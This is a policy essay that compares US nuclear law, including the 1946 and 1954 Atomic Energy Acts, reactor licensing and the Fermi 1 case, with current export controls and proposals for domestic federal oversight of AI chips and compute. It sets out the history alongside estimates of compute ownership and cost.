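# Nuclear licensing at home and nuclear export controls as a precedent for AI computing power

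## The Atomic Energy Acts and the dispute over AI chips

The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 put nuclear materials, plants and knowledge under US federal control. Each Act regulated both domestic use and exports. Since 2022 the federal government has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI systems, but Congress has passed no comparable statute governing those chips inside the country. This contrast has brought the nuclear Acts into the debate over how far federal power over AI should reach.

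### Fissile material and the hard step towards a bomb

Fissile material is material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a suitable atom, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split neighbouring nuclei. As Fenton (2023) explains in *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, the process is the same whether it runs slowly in a reactor or all at once in a weapon. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago first controlled a chain reaction in 1942. The relevant materials are uranium-235, plutonium and, less often, uranium-233. The 1946 Act calls them "fissionable material" and the 1954 Act "special nuclear material".

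All of them are hard to get. Uranium from the ground is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. The two are isotopes, forms of one element that differ slightly in weight. Their chemistry is almost identical, so ordinary chemical processes cannot separate them. An enrichment plant uses the difference in weight, usually by repeating a very small separation many times until the share of uranium-235 is high enough. Most power reactors need a share of 3 to 5 per cent, while a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. The same kind of plant can produce either.

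Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, but it forms inside nuclear reactors. A controlled chain reaction in the fuel releases heat and neutrons. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and becomes plutonium through radioactive decay. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, a chemical plant can extract it from the used fuel. Uranium-233 forms from thorium in a similar way. A reactor that makes electricity therefore makes plutonium too, so a government cannot regulate bomb materials without also regulating part of the power industry.

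The cost of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, gives a measure of the difficulty. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at about $1.9 billion, not adjusted for inflation. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee complex that enriched uranium, cost $1.19 billion. Hanford, the site in Washington State whose reactors made plutonium, cost $390 million, and Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the weapon, cost $74 million. By August 1945 the project had produced four devices. *The price of the Manhattan Project*, by the historian of nuclear secrecy Wellerstein (2013), estimates from the same figures that about 80 per cent of the money went on plants for fissile material and 4 per cent on Los Alamos.

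Wellerstein uses those proportions to explain why Germany never came close to a bomb. Its physicists were not far behind in theory, but the country never turned laboratory understanding into an industrial programme. Physicists in many countries understood chain reactions before Hiroshima, but they lacked the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of enormous plants. A government that controls the plants and their product can therefore largely control who gets the weapon, even after the science has spread. Much of nuclear law rests on this reasoning, and writers on AI have borrowed it.

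### The law from 1946 to 1978

Congress took about ten months to agree on a peacetime law for atomic energy, and the dispute was mainly over who in the government should control it. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* dates the start to October 1945, when the May-Johnson bill, drafted with help from War Department advisers, reached Congress. Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against the military influence and secrecy the bill allowed, and President Harry Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill put civilians in charge. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, the Senate approved it on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five civilians, took over the army's monopoly on atomic energy.

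President Dwight Eisenhower signed the 1954 Act on 30 August, almost nine months after promoting civilian nuclear power in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations. The Act let private companies own and run reactors if the AEC licensed them. Eisenhower (1954), in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, presented the change as fulfilling a promise in the 1946 Act to strengthen free competition in private enterprise.

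The fuel in those reactors remained federal property for another ten years. On 26 August 1964, President Lyndon Johnson signed a law that let private firms own it. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), Johnson said the government would keep the control it needed to meet its responsibilities "abroad and here at home". A single sentence in section 20 of the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (U.S. Congress, 1964) preserved the AEC's authority over both nuclear material inside the country and material leaving it.

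Congress broke up the AEC in 1974. It gave civilian regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and weapons and the promotion of nuclear power to what is now the Department of Energy, according to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*. Critics had objected, as the NRC recounts in a short history of its first fifty years, that an agency with a duty to promote an industry should not also regulate its safety. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 then set criteria for the nuclear exports that the NRC licenses, so the same agency decides on reactors at home and shipments abroad. The NRC is still issuing new domestic licences, including one in 2026 for a commercial plant in Kentucky that will enrich uranium by laser, which it granted after a 16-month review.

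### AI chips, compute and the comparison with fissile material

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres. During training, a model learns from data through repeated small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that make it up. Lawmakers often measure the size of a training run by the total number of operations it takes, and a common threshold is 10^26. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 such operations a second at full speed, so one chip would take more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand chips would take about four months.

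The most powerful AI, like the bomb, requires industrial facilities as well as knowledge. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the political scientist Hatz (2025) summarises the case that Girish Sastry and colleagues made in 2024 for governing AI through its hardware. Because chips are physical objects made in a concentrated supply chain, governments can control them in ways they cannot control data or algorithms, much as they controlled uranium and plutonium after the physics was already known.

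Sastry and colleagues also noted where the analogy fails. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder for inspectors to find. Trained models, unlike plutonium, can also be copied, so once a model's weights leak or its developer publishes them, other people can run it without repeating the training. Chip controls therefore limit who can make a powerful model more than who can use one, and they lose some of their value each time a developer releases weights to the public.

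### The present dispute

Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export advanced AI chips to certain countries and buyers, above all China. These controls have supporters in both parties. Wilkins (2026), who criticizes the policy in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, notes that both Brett Guthrie, a conservative Republican, and Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat, support it. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a bill to put location tracking on advanced chips, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting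 loopholes that China can exploit.

The executive branch has been less consistent. The Trump administration licensed sales of the older H200 to China in May 2026, but late in the year it tightened controls with a BIS rule closing a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in data centres outside China. The industry, with the notable exception of Anthropic, has lobbied hard against the bills in Congress. In a letter quoted by Roll Call, its trade groups told congressional leaders that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control over American technology" does harm.

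Domestic compute oversight would reach the chips that stay in the United States. It could include risk assessments and pre-approvals, reports on how data centres use their capacity, and a regulatory check that a model must pass before release (Belfield, 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Many politicians and analysts who want strict export controls reject such rules. These China hawks put military and technological advantage over China first, so they logically support export licences, which hold back China, and oppose domestic licences, which hold back the American companies that are supposed to stay ahead.

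It is hard to say how many people hold exactly this pair of views, because one cannot tell from a vote to track chips abroad what a member of Congress thinks of data centres in Virginia. Wariness about regulating AI at home is easier to find. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, has proposed that national laboratories test the largest AI models for nuclear-related security risks. Although the measure is light, an aide took care to tell reporters "That's not putting guardrails on it", according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). Maloy said she did not want to over-regulate.

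Some hawks want restraint both on American developers and on chip exports. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note of December 2026, describes an argument that it associates with Anthropic and many "tech hawks". According to this argument, if AI systems that build their own successors are dangerous enough to justify speed limits on American developers, the United States can accept those limits only if it also uses export controls to slow China. The camp that favours tight chip controls is therefore divided on domestic limits, and the nuclear precedent is relevant to only part of that camp.

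The nuclear record counts against the hawkish case for export controls alone. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on the bomb and a rival it feared, yet it still put atomic energy under federal control at home. By the usual account, the people most worried about the Soviet Union were in favour. Writers on the security side have begun to make the comparison too. *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), published in the National Interest and carried on the website of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, invokes Eisenhower's 1953 speech in support of clear federal rules for AI. That is a much vaguer proposal than a licensing requirement, and a firm that wants one lenient national standard could support it.

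### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

Scholars have often compared AI with nuclear technology, but seldom on this point. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear domain and sorted them by the problem they address. Some cover the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed plans for international control after the war. Others cover strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, or domestic safety regulation.

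Much of the attention goes to international bodies, and the most popular model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons. The idea's prominent backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who cited the agency as a precedent before the Senate in May 2023, as the historian Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Most of the academic studies in Hatz's review are less enthusiastic. They point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, and the absence of any AI disaster that has persuaded governments as Hiroshima did.

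Work on domestic regulation forms what Hatz calls a "relatively new category", in which researchers draw on nuclear power mainly for lessons about accidents. They study the NRC alongside the regulators of aviation, medicines and finance. Some, for example, recommend requiring AI developers to demonstrate that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, as nuclear operators must, while others borrow from the liability rules for reactor accidents. These proposals concern safety, but the Acts of 1946 and 1954 were also meant to keep fissile material and the means of making it out of the wrong hands. The precedents Hatz describes do not include the Acts' pairing of domestic and export controls in one statute.

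A few works come closer to this comparison. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz classes as strategy literature, would have participating states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that stay outside. It contains both halves of the nuclear bargain, but O'Keefe modeled it on Eisenhower's diplomacy rather than on American statute. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* examines how the secrecy provisions of the Atomic Energy Act might apply to AI models.

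Hatz defends the analogy against the common complaint that the two technologies are too different, arguing that a comparison can supply concepts, warn of what will fail, or make bold proposals discussable even if the two cases don't match closely. This defence is good, but it gives less support to the argument that hawks who once accepted domestic control ought to accept it again, because that argument needs the two cases to be alike in whatever made domestic control acceptable. One reason for caution, which Röhrlich gives, is that states held most of the risky nuclear technology in the 1950s, whereas industry drives AI. Röhrlich also doubts that nuclear technology ever had a natural line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments negotiated that line and often fought over it, so the nuclear case is somewhat less tidy, and perhaps somewhat closer to AI, than people on either side tend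 to assume.

Whether the precedent can be used against today's China hawks thus depends on two questions. Did the politicians and officials who most feared the Soviet Union actively support federal control of nuclear material at home as well as limits on its export, or did they only accept a domestic system that others had built for other reasons? If they wanted both, do their reasons still hold for compute, which private companies own, sell worldwide and use for much besides weapons?

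## Who could own fissile material, and who owns AI chips

From 1946 to 1964, no private person or company could own fissile material in the United States. Section 5 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made all of it, including any produced later, the property of the AEC. By contrast, companies bought and still own most AI chips, and the federal government is one customer among many. Opponents of domestic compute oversight can therefore object that the nuclear-era government was managing its own property, whereas a rule for data centres would interfere with other people's. This objection fits the 1946 law, but it fits poorly after 1964, when private ownership of fissile material became legal.

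### The ownership rules of 1946

Section 4 of the Act covers enrichment plants, reactors that make plutonium, and the chemical works that extract it. Congress made the AEC the sole owner of these production plants and made it a crime for anyone else to own one or to produce fissile material. Laboratories could keep small research facilities if the AEC judged that these could not make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Outside research, a company needed a licence to build or buy a plant, or an important part designed for one.

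Under Section 5, nobody could keep title to fissile material, but the AEC had to compensate anyone who already owned some and anyone who later made some lawfully in privately financed research. Researchers, doctors and licensed users could borrow material, though never enough for a weapon. The AEC had to recall it from any borrower who ignored the safety rules or put it to an undeclared use.

Sixty days after the Act took effect, it became unlawful to hold or transfer fissile material without the AEC's permission, to export or import it, or to take part in producing it abroad. The AEC could not authorise exports, so fissile material stayed in the country unless a treaty or an agreement approved by Congress provided otherwise.

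The criminal penalties Congress set in 1946 were the same for domestic offences and exports. Owning a plant, holding material without permission and exporting it each carried up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The maximum rose to twenty years and $20,000 if the offender meant to help a foreign nation. If the offender meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death.

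Congress let ordinary uranium and thorium, which the Act calls "source material", remain private property, but anyone who transferred, received or exported them after mining needed a licence, and the AEC could requisition them. Congress also reserved the uranium in public lands for the government. It revoked every patent useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons and promised to compensate the holders.

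As property, an AI chip has more in common with an enrichment plant than with fissile material, the usual comparison in writing on AI. The chip is durable equipment, and the dangerous product is the model it helps produce. A chip ownership law modeled on the 1946 Act would therefore draw on section 4, including its exemption for installations too small to matter, at least as much as on section 5.

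### Government plants and company staff

The AEC owned the plants, but the U.S. Congress allowed it to hire companies to produce fissile material in them, as the Manhattan Project had done. Union Carbide ran the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge. General Electric took over Hanford from DuPont in 1946 and ran its reactors for nearly two decades. The companies supplied managers, engineers and workers, while the government owned the buildings, the uranium and the plutonium.

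The Act also set some terms of these contracts. Contractors needed the AEC's consent to subcontract work. They also had to report on their activities, follow the AEC's safety and security rules, and submit to frequent inspection by its employees. The President decided at least once a year how much fissile material the plants would make.

In January 1964 President Johnson announced a cut in the production of plutonium and enriched uranium. He didn't need a new statute or any company's consent, because the government owned the plants and set their output. The Atomic Energy Commission then picked four of its 14 plutonium reactors for closure and began to reduce the electricity supply to its three enrichment plants, so that by 1968 they would produce 40 per cent less enriched uranium than it had planned (Atomic Energy Commission, 1965).

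Ownership also made the government responsible for the local effects of job cuts. Hanford employed 8,300 people, and the AEC at first expected to cut about 24 per cent of those jobs. The government had built the nearby town of Richland and was still supporting it financially. When the AEC replaced the single contractor at Hanford with several, it considered each firm's plans to bring other work to the area. It also let one of them, the Battelle Memorial Institute, use the government's laboratories for private research.

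### Federal fuel in private reactors

The 1954 Act allowed companies to own reactors, but section 52 kept all fissile material under federal ownership. The Act's opening findings described federal title as essential to the common defence and security. An electricity company could therefore own its reactor but had to lease the enriched uranium inside it, paying one charge for using the material and another for the part the reactor consumed. The company did not own the plutonium that formed in the fuel either. According to notes to the statute on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal law, a licence condition gave the government title to all fissile material a licensed plant used or produced.

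Leasing spared the young industry from having to buy fuel, but it left the government to finance a stock that would grow with every new reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked Congress to end the system in March 1963, after several years of informal discussion with industry and the Joint Committee, the congressional body that oversaw the AEC. The AEC said federal ownership might tie up three or four billion dollars in reactor fuel by 1980. Companies supported the bill even though buying their own fuel would slightly raise the cost of power, by an estimated 0.02 to 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour. When President Johnson signed the bill, he said the old requirement was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and that both parties supported the change.

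The change to compulsory private ownership of reactor fuel took nine years. Companies could first own fissile material when the law took effect in August 1964. From 1971 the AEC would supply power reactors only by selling them fuel or by enriching a customer's own uranium for a fee. By the middle of 1973 every power company had to buy the fuel it had leased or give it back.

Federal control survived all of this. U.S. Congress (1964) rewrote the purposes of the 1954 Act to provide for control of fissile material "whether owned by the Government or others". Under the new wording, nobody could own, possess, transfer, import or export the material without a licence. The AEC had to refuse a licence if it found a threat to the common defence and security or an unreasonable risk to public health. It could still requisition material for compensation, and it kept its enrichment plants, through which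 most private reactor fuel had to pass.

The 1964 law is therefore a better precedent for AI chips than the 1946 Act. Congress gave up federal ownership but kept federal control, at the height of the Cold War and with industry's approval, which answers the objection that control depended on ownership. But the law gave nuclear companies a right they had never had, to own fissile material under licence, and they welcomed it. Companies that own AI chips bought them without needing a licence, so a licensing law would take away some of their existing freedom, and they would probably resist it.

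### Who owns AI compute

The private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Government and academic laboratories ran many of the leading early AI supercomputers. The capacity of public clusters has kept growing, by a factor of 1.8 a year, but private capacity has grown faster, by a factor of 2.7 a year.

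Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter, equal to roughly five million H100s, mostly in chips it designed itself. Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

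The location of the chips matters more for American law than the nationality of their owners. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A domestic rule would thus apply to most of the supply, whereas export licences affect only what leaves or might leave. This favours domestic oversight if the worry is what powerful AI might do, whoever builds it, but much less so if the worry is only about China.

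The companies that build the most advanced models often do not own the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, which own data centres and sell time on them. The estimates of use below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and are uncertain. Google DeepMind's true figure, for example, could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the rated speed of any chip as a number of Nvidia H100s.

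| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | SpaceX, partly with outside investors |

Together the five developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents. If Google's 5 million are a quarter of the world's stock, the total is about 20 million, and the five developers used only about 30 per cent of it. Much of the rest is used for work that few people would call dangerous. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Google and Meta use AI chips heavily to choose advertisements and recommend content. In 1946, by contrast, fissile material had hardly any established use outside weapons and research,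 so Congress could take all of it without disrupting an existing business.

Renting also complicates any law that regulates owners. Microsoft may own a cluster without knowing in detail what a tenant trains on it, and the tenant can move to another provider. In 1964, Congress required a licence both to own fissile material and to possess it. A similar law for compute could address the problem by placing one duty on the cloud company and another on the developer that rents from it.

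### What a transfer like that of 1946 would cost

By 1946 the federal government had already paid for almost everything the Act placed under its ownership. Section 9 required the President to transfer to the AEC the fissile material, plants, weapons and technical information that belonged to the army's Manhattan District and other agencies, so by far the largest transfer was from one part of the government to another. The compensation clauses covered what remained, such as patents, ore and small private holdings. An owner who thought the AEC's offer was too low could take half of it at once and sue for the rest.

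The government has no such starting point in AI, because the investment and the intellectual property are mainly private, as Poneman notes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024). If the government wanted title, it would have to pay for it, because the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation, which courts usually measure by market value.

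Published figures allow a rough estimate of the bill. At the start of 2026 the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, which would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so the facilities needed roughly 20 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Twenty would cost $760 billion, and a 72 per cent American share would be about $550 billion.

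That sum is already out of date. By May 2026 capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, so a transfer at the end of 2026 would probably cost well over $1 trillion. Older chips would sell for less than they originally cost, although a shortage could raise the price of newer ones. Epoch AI advises against using its ownership data to value companies' assets, and the estimate is reliable only as an order of magnitude. It also leaves out the models, the staff and the value of the businesses, which the government would have to pay for if it took over whole companies.

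The Manhattan Project's $1.9 billion would be about $35 billion in today's prices, slightly less than the cost of one large data centre. When Congress let private companies own fissile material, the government expected to save three or four billion dollars by giving up title to reactor fuel. Those savings would be $30 billion to $40 billion today, about the cost of a single AI campus.

The bill would also keep growing, because new computing capacity doubles every nine months. A government that took today's chips would have to keep buying at the same pace, or its chips would soon be older than those being installed elsewhere. Many parties would also have claims on the data centres, since outside investors own parts of some jointly with the technology companies, and other data centres serve as security for loans.

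Copying the research exemption of 1946 would barely reduce the cost. Suppose Congress exempted every installation too small to perform 10^26 operations in four months, which means those with fewer than about ten thousand H100s. Universities and small firms would keep their machines, but ten thousand H100s are 0.2 per cent of what Google has, and the five largest owners hold most of the compute.

A president could hardly carry out such a transfer without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War because no statute had authorised it. A licensing requirement avoids most of these difficulties. Courts do not normally treat one as a taking of property, so the government would owe the owners little or nothing. On cost alone, anyone who wants federal control of compute has good reason to prefer licensing, the method used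 in 1964.

### Public stakes and private decisions

Few people in Washington have proposed anything like the ownership rules of 1946, even when they borrow the language of the time. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress and takes a hard line on China, had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. The program would have provided long-term contracts and funding to private AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the state would not have owned their property or the results.

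Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a widely read 2024 essay. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some form of project to build superhuman AI, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud companies and AI laboratories. This would be rather like the AEC's contracts with Union Carbide and General Electric, in which companies did the work under government direction, except that the companies would supply the facilities.

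In August 2025 the federal government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, paying largely with grants it had already promised the company. The stake came without a board seat and gives officials no say over who uses Intel's chips or for what. It gives the government far less control than the 1964 licence did, even though that licence involved no public ownership.

There is also a case against nationalising AI on security grounds. Most technologies with military uses, including electricity and computing, have remained largely private, and a government can often keep a military lead by controlling only the last steps of production. If AI is a general input to industry, like electricity, state ownership of all the chips would be a very expensive way to control a small number of dangerous uses. The argument is weaker if the danger lies in the general-purpose model itself,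 because the last step of production is then the model's release to the public.

At present the heads of AI companies decide whether to release a model. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. In both cases a single person makes a decision that could harm millions. Gibbons acknowledges an important difference, which is that a released model does its damage later, when users turn it to malicious ends. Another difference is that voters choose the president, while executives answer mainly to boards and investors. Under the 1946 Act the AEC could make bombs only with the President's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. Congress has not given any official comparable authority over the release of AI models.

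## Licences to build and run reactors, and what exists for large AI training runs

Under the 1954 Act, a company that wanted to generate electricity from a reactor needed the AEC's permission to build it, run it and hold the fuel. The reactor's operators needed their own licences. No American law requires similar permission for a data centre or a training run. Since 2023 the federal government has tried a reporting requirement, which it dropped within fifteen months, and a voluntary scheme for testing models before release.

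### From application to operating licence

Section 101 of the 1954 Act made it unlawful to build, acquire, possess, import or export a reactor without a licence, so the same sentence governed domestic reactors and sales abroad. The rule also covered plants that produce or separate fissile material, and important parts designed for those plants or for reactors. Congress set no numerical threshold and let the AEC decide which equipment could use or make enough fissile material to matter for national defence, or could affect public health.

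The AEC could issue two main classes of licence. Section 103 was for commercial plants, but the AEC could use it only after finding in writing that a type of reactor had "practical value" for industry. Section 104 was for medical and research reactors and for plants built to demonstrate a design, and the AEC had to regulate these as lightly as defence and public safety allowed. The AEC made no finding of practical value in the 1950s or 1960s, so it licensed even large power stations as research and development until Congress removed the requirement in 1970. Under a compute law with a lighter track for research, commercial training runs could likewise be licensed as research, since AI developers can plausibly describe almost any training run that way.

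An applicant had to describe, under oath, the design, the site, and the amount, kind and source of the fissile material it needed. The AEC could also ask about its finances, character and citizenship. A commercial plant had to serve a purpose that justified the quantity of nuclear material it would use, and its owner had to accept the AEC's safety standards and share technical information. Before licensing a commercial power station, the AEC had to notify local regulators and utilities, publish the application in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette) for four consecutive weeks, and ask the Attorney General whether the licence would harm competition.

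The AEC's own staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside specialists, then examined the plans (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). The commissioners read both sets of advice and decided whether to grant a construction permit, which lapsed if the company missed its completion date without good reason. Once the plant was finished, the company updated its application. The AEC could issue an operating licence only after finding that the reactor matched the application and would operate safely and lawfully. The initial licence lasted up to forty years, a limit Congress chose because utilities took about that long to pay off a coal-fired station.

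The fuel, which the government still owned, needed its own licence under section 53, separate from the reactor's. As in 1946, the terms had to keep users from building a weapon. A compute law could make a similar division, with a permit for the data centre and different rules for whoever holds the weights of a powerful model.

The AEC kept control after a plant opened. It inspected the site, required records and reports, and licensed each operator individually. Nobody could transfer a licence without its written consent, even indirectly through a change in control of the company. The AEC could alter existing licences by issuing new rules. It could revoke a licence for a false statement, a broken rule, or a newly discovered problem that would have justified refusal at the start, and it could take back the fuel at once. In cases of extreme importance to defence or safety, it could enter a plant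 and run it before going through the usual legal procedures.

Congress also barred the AEC from licensing any company that the agency had reason to believe was owned, controlled or dominated by a foreign citizen, company or government. That bar stood for seventy years, until the ADVANCE Act of July 2024 opened reactor licences to owners from India and most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich democracies, provided the NRC finds no threat to security or safety.

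Unlike reactor owners, companies do not have to prove that they are American before installing large numbers of AI chips. A federal committee can review some foreign investments for security risks. The founding investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, included MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund.

### The Fermi 1 dispute

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build the reactor later called Fermi 1. The site was at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from Toledo. The reactor was a fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses by turning uranium-238 into plutonium. Its designers expected it to produce about 1.2 units of fissile material for every unit consumed. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with ordinary water-cooled reactors.

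The advisory committee told the AEC that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". The AEC did not pass this warning on to Congress. In June 1956 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip at a budget hearing that he planned to attend PRDC's ground-breaking ceremony in August, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray, who was arguing for more research money, disclosed the advisory committee's doubts. The Joint Committee demanded the report. The AEC offered a copy only on condition of secrecy, and the Joint Committee rejected that condition. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy at all.

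In August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue one before the applicant had met reasonable safety requirements, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". Murray voted against approving a reactor whose safety was in doubt, even though three years earlier he had warned of a "nuclear power race" and predicted that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won.

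Three labour unions then challenged the permit, in the first contested licensing case under the 1954 Act. The AEC held hearings for seven months in 1957 and confirmed its decision in May 1959. A federal appeals court set the permit aside in June 1960, and a year later the Supreme Court restored it by seven votes to two. PRDC had been building the reactor since before 1958.

In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), a majority of the Supreme Court held that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could make a more tentative safety finding before a reactor was built than before it operated. The majority said Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure, because reactor technology was changing quickly and engineers might solve a problem during construction. The Power Reactor Development Company was building at its own risk, since the AEC would have no authority to consider how much the company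 had spent when it applied to operate the plant. Even with a licence to operate, the company could raise the reactor to full power only in stages, with a public hearing at each.

Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, thought this unrealistic. He wrote that "when millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant". Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry in the 1954 debates. Utilities had complained of the opposite danger, that the AEC might refuse to license a plant they had already paid for, and Congress had left the bill unchanged.

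The AEC allowed Fermi 1 to start in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked some of the coolant and part of the fuel melted. The accident injured nobody, and the reactor ran again briefly before closing in 1972. The accident suggests that the advisory committee's doubts were reasonable, though it does not show which justices read the statute correctly.

### Promotion, regulation and the split of 1974

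The AEC had enormous legal power over private reactors but used it gently. It did keep reactors out of the centres of large cities, by an informal rule, and its early radiation standards followed the best scientific advice available. Walker and Wellock, who wrote their history as NRC employees but are frank about its predecessor, say the AEC was gentle because it had to make weapons and promote nuclear power as well as protect the public from it. Commissioner Willard Libby feared in 1955 that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", and many of his colleagues agreed.

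The AEC was also under pressure to get reactors built. Utilities hesitated over the cost of reactors and the risk of accidents, while the Joint Committee threatened to have the government build plants if private companies were too slow. The AEC offered companies free research in its laboratories and waived fuel charges for seven years. Walker and Wellock argue that AEC officials found it easier to assume that someone would answer the safety questions than that someone would build the reactors.

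After the Fermi 1 permit, Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, asked his staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. They advised against it, mainly because they thought a separate regulator would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress made smaller changes in 1957, when it gave the advisory committee a basis in law, required the AEC to publish the committee's reports, and required a public hearing on every reactor application.

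The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, the Price-Anderson Act. The Act provided $500 million of federal accident insurance for each reactor, on top of the $60 million private insurers would offer. General Electric had threatened to stop work on a plant in Illinois without this insurance. Reactor companies were thus asking for more federal involvement while worrying about federal rules.

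The conflict of duties grew worse as reactors grew larger. By the late 1960s experts feared that a melting core might break through the containment building, which left the emergency cooling system as the main defence. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out through the break in the pipe without reaching the core. The test equipment differed a good deal from a real reactor, so the result was far from conclusive. The AEC nevertheless tried to keep the result from becoming known, even to the Joint Committee, while it drafted temporary rules. The agency had already moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to the development of breeders.

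News of the tests got out, and the AEC had to hold 135 days of hearings on cooling systems. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had made a "mockery" of a new law requiring agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. That October the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told a meeting of industrial groups that the agency would stop fighting their political battles and act as a referee.

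Congress completed the separation with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, seventeen years after Anderson's staff had advised against it. The NRC opened in January 1975 with no duty to promote nuclear power. Anyone designing an AI regulator would face the same two problems. Experts are scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than the government can. The Commerce Department, the obvious home for a new office, already has the job of promoting American technology.

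### Federal measures on compute since 2023

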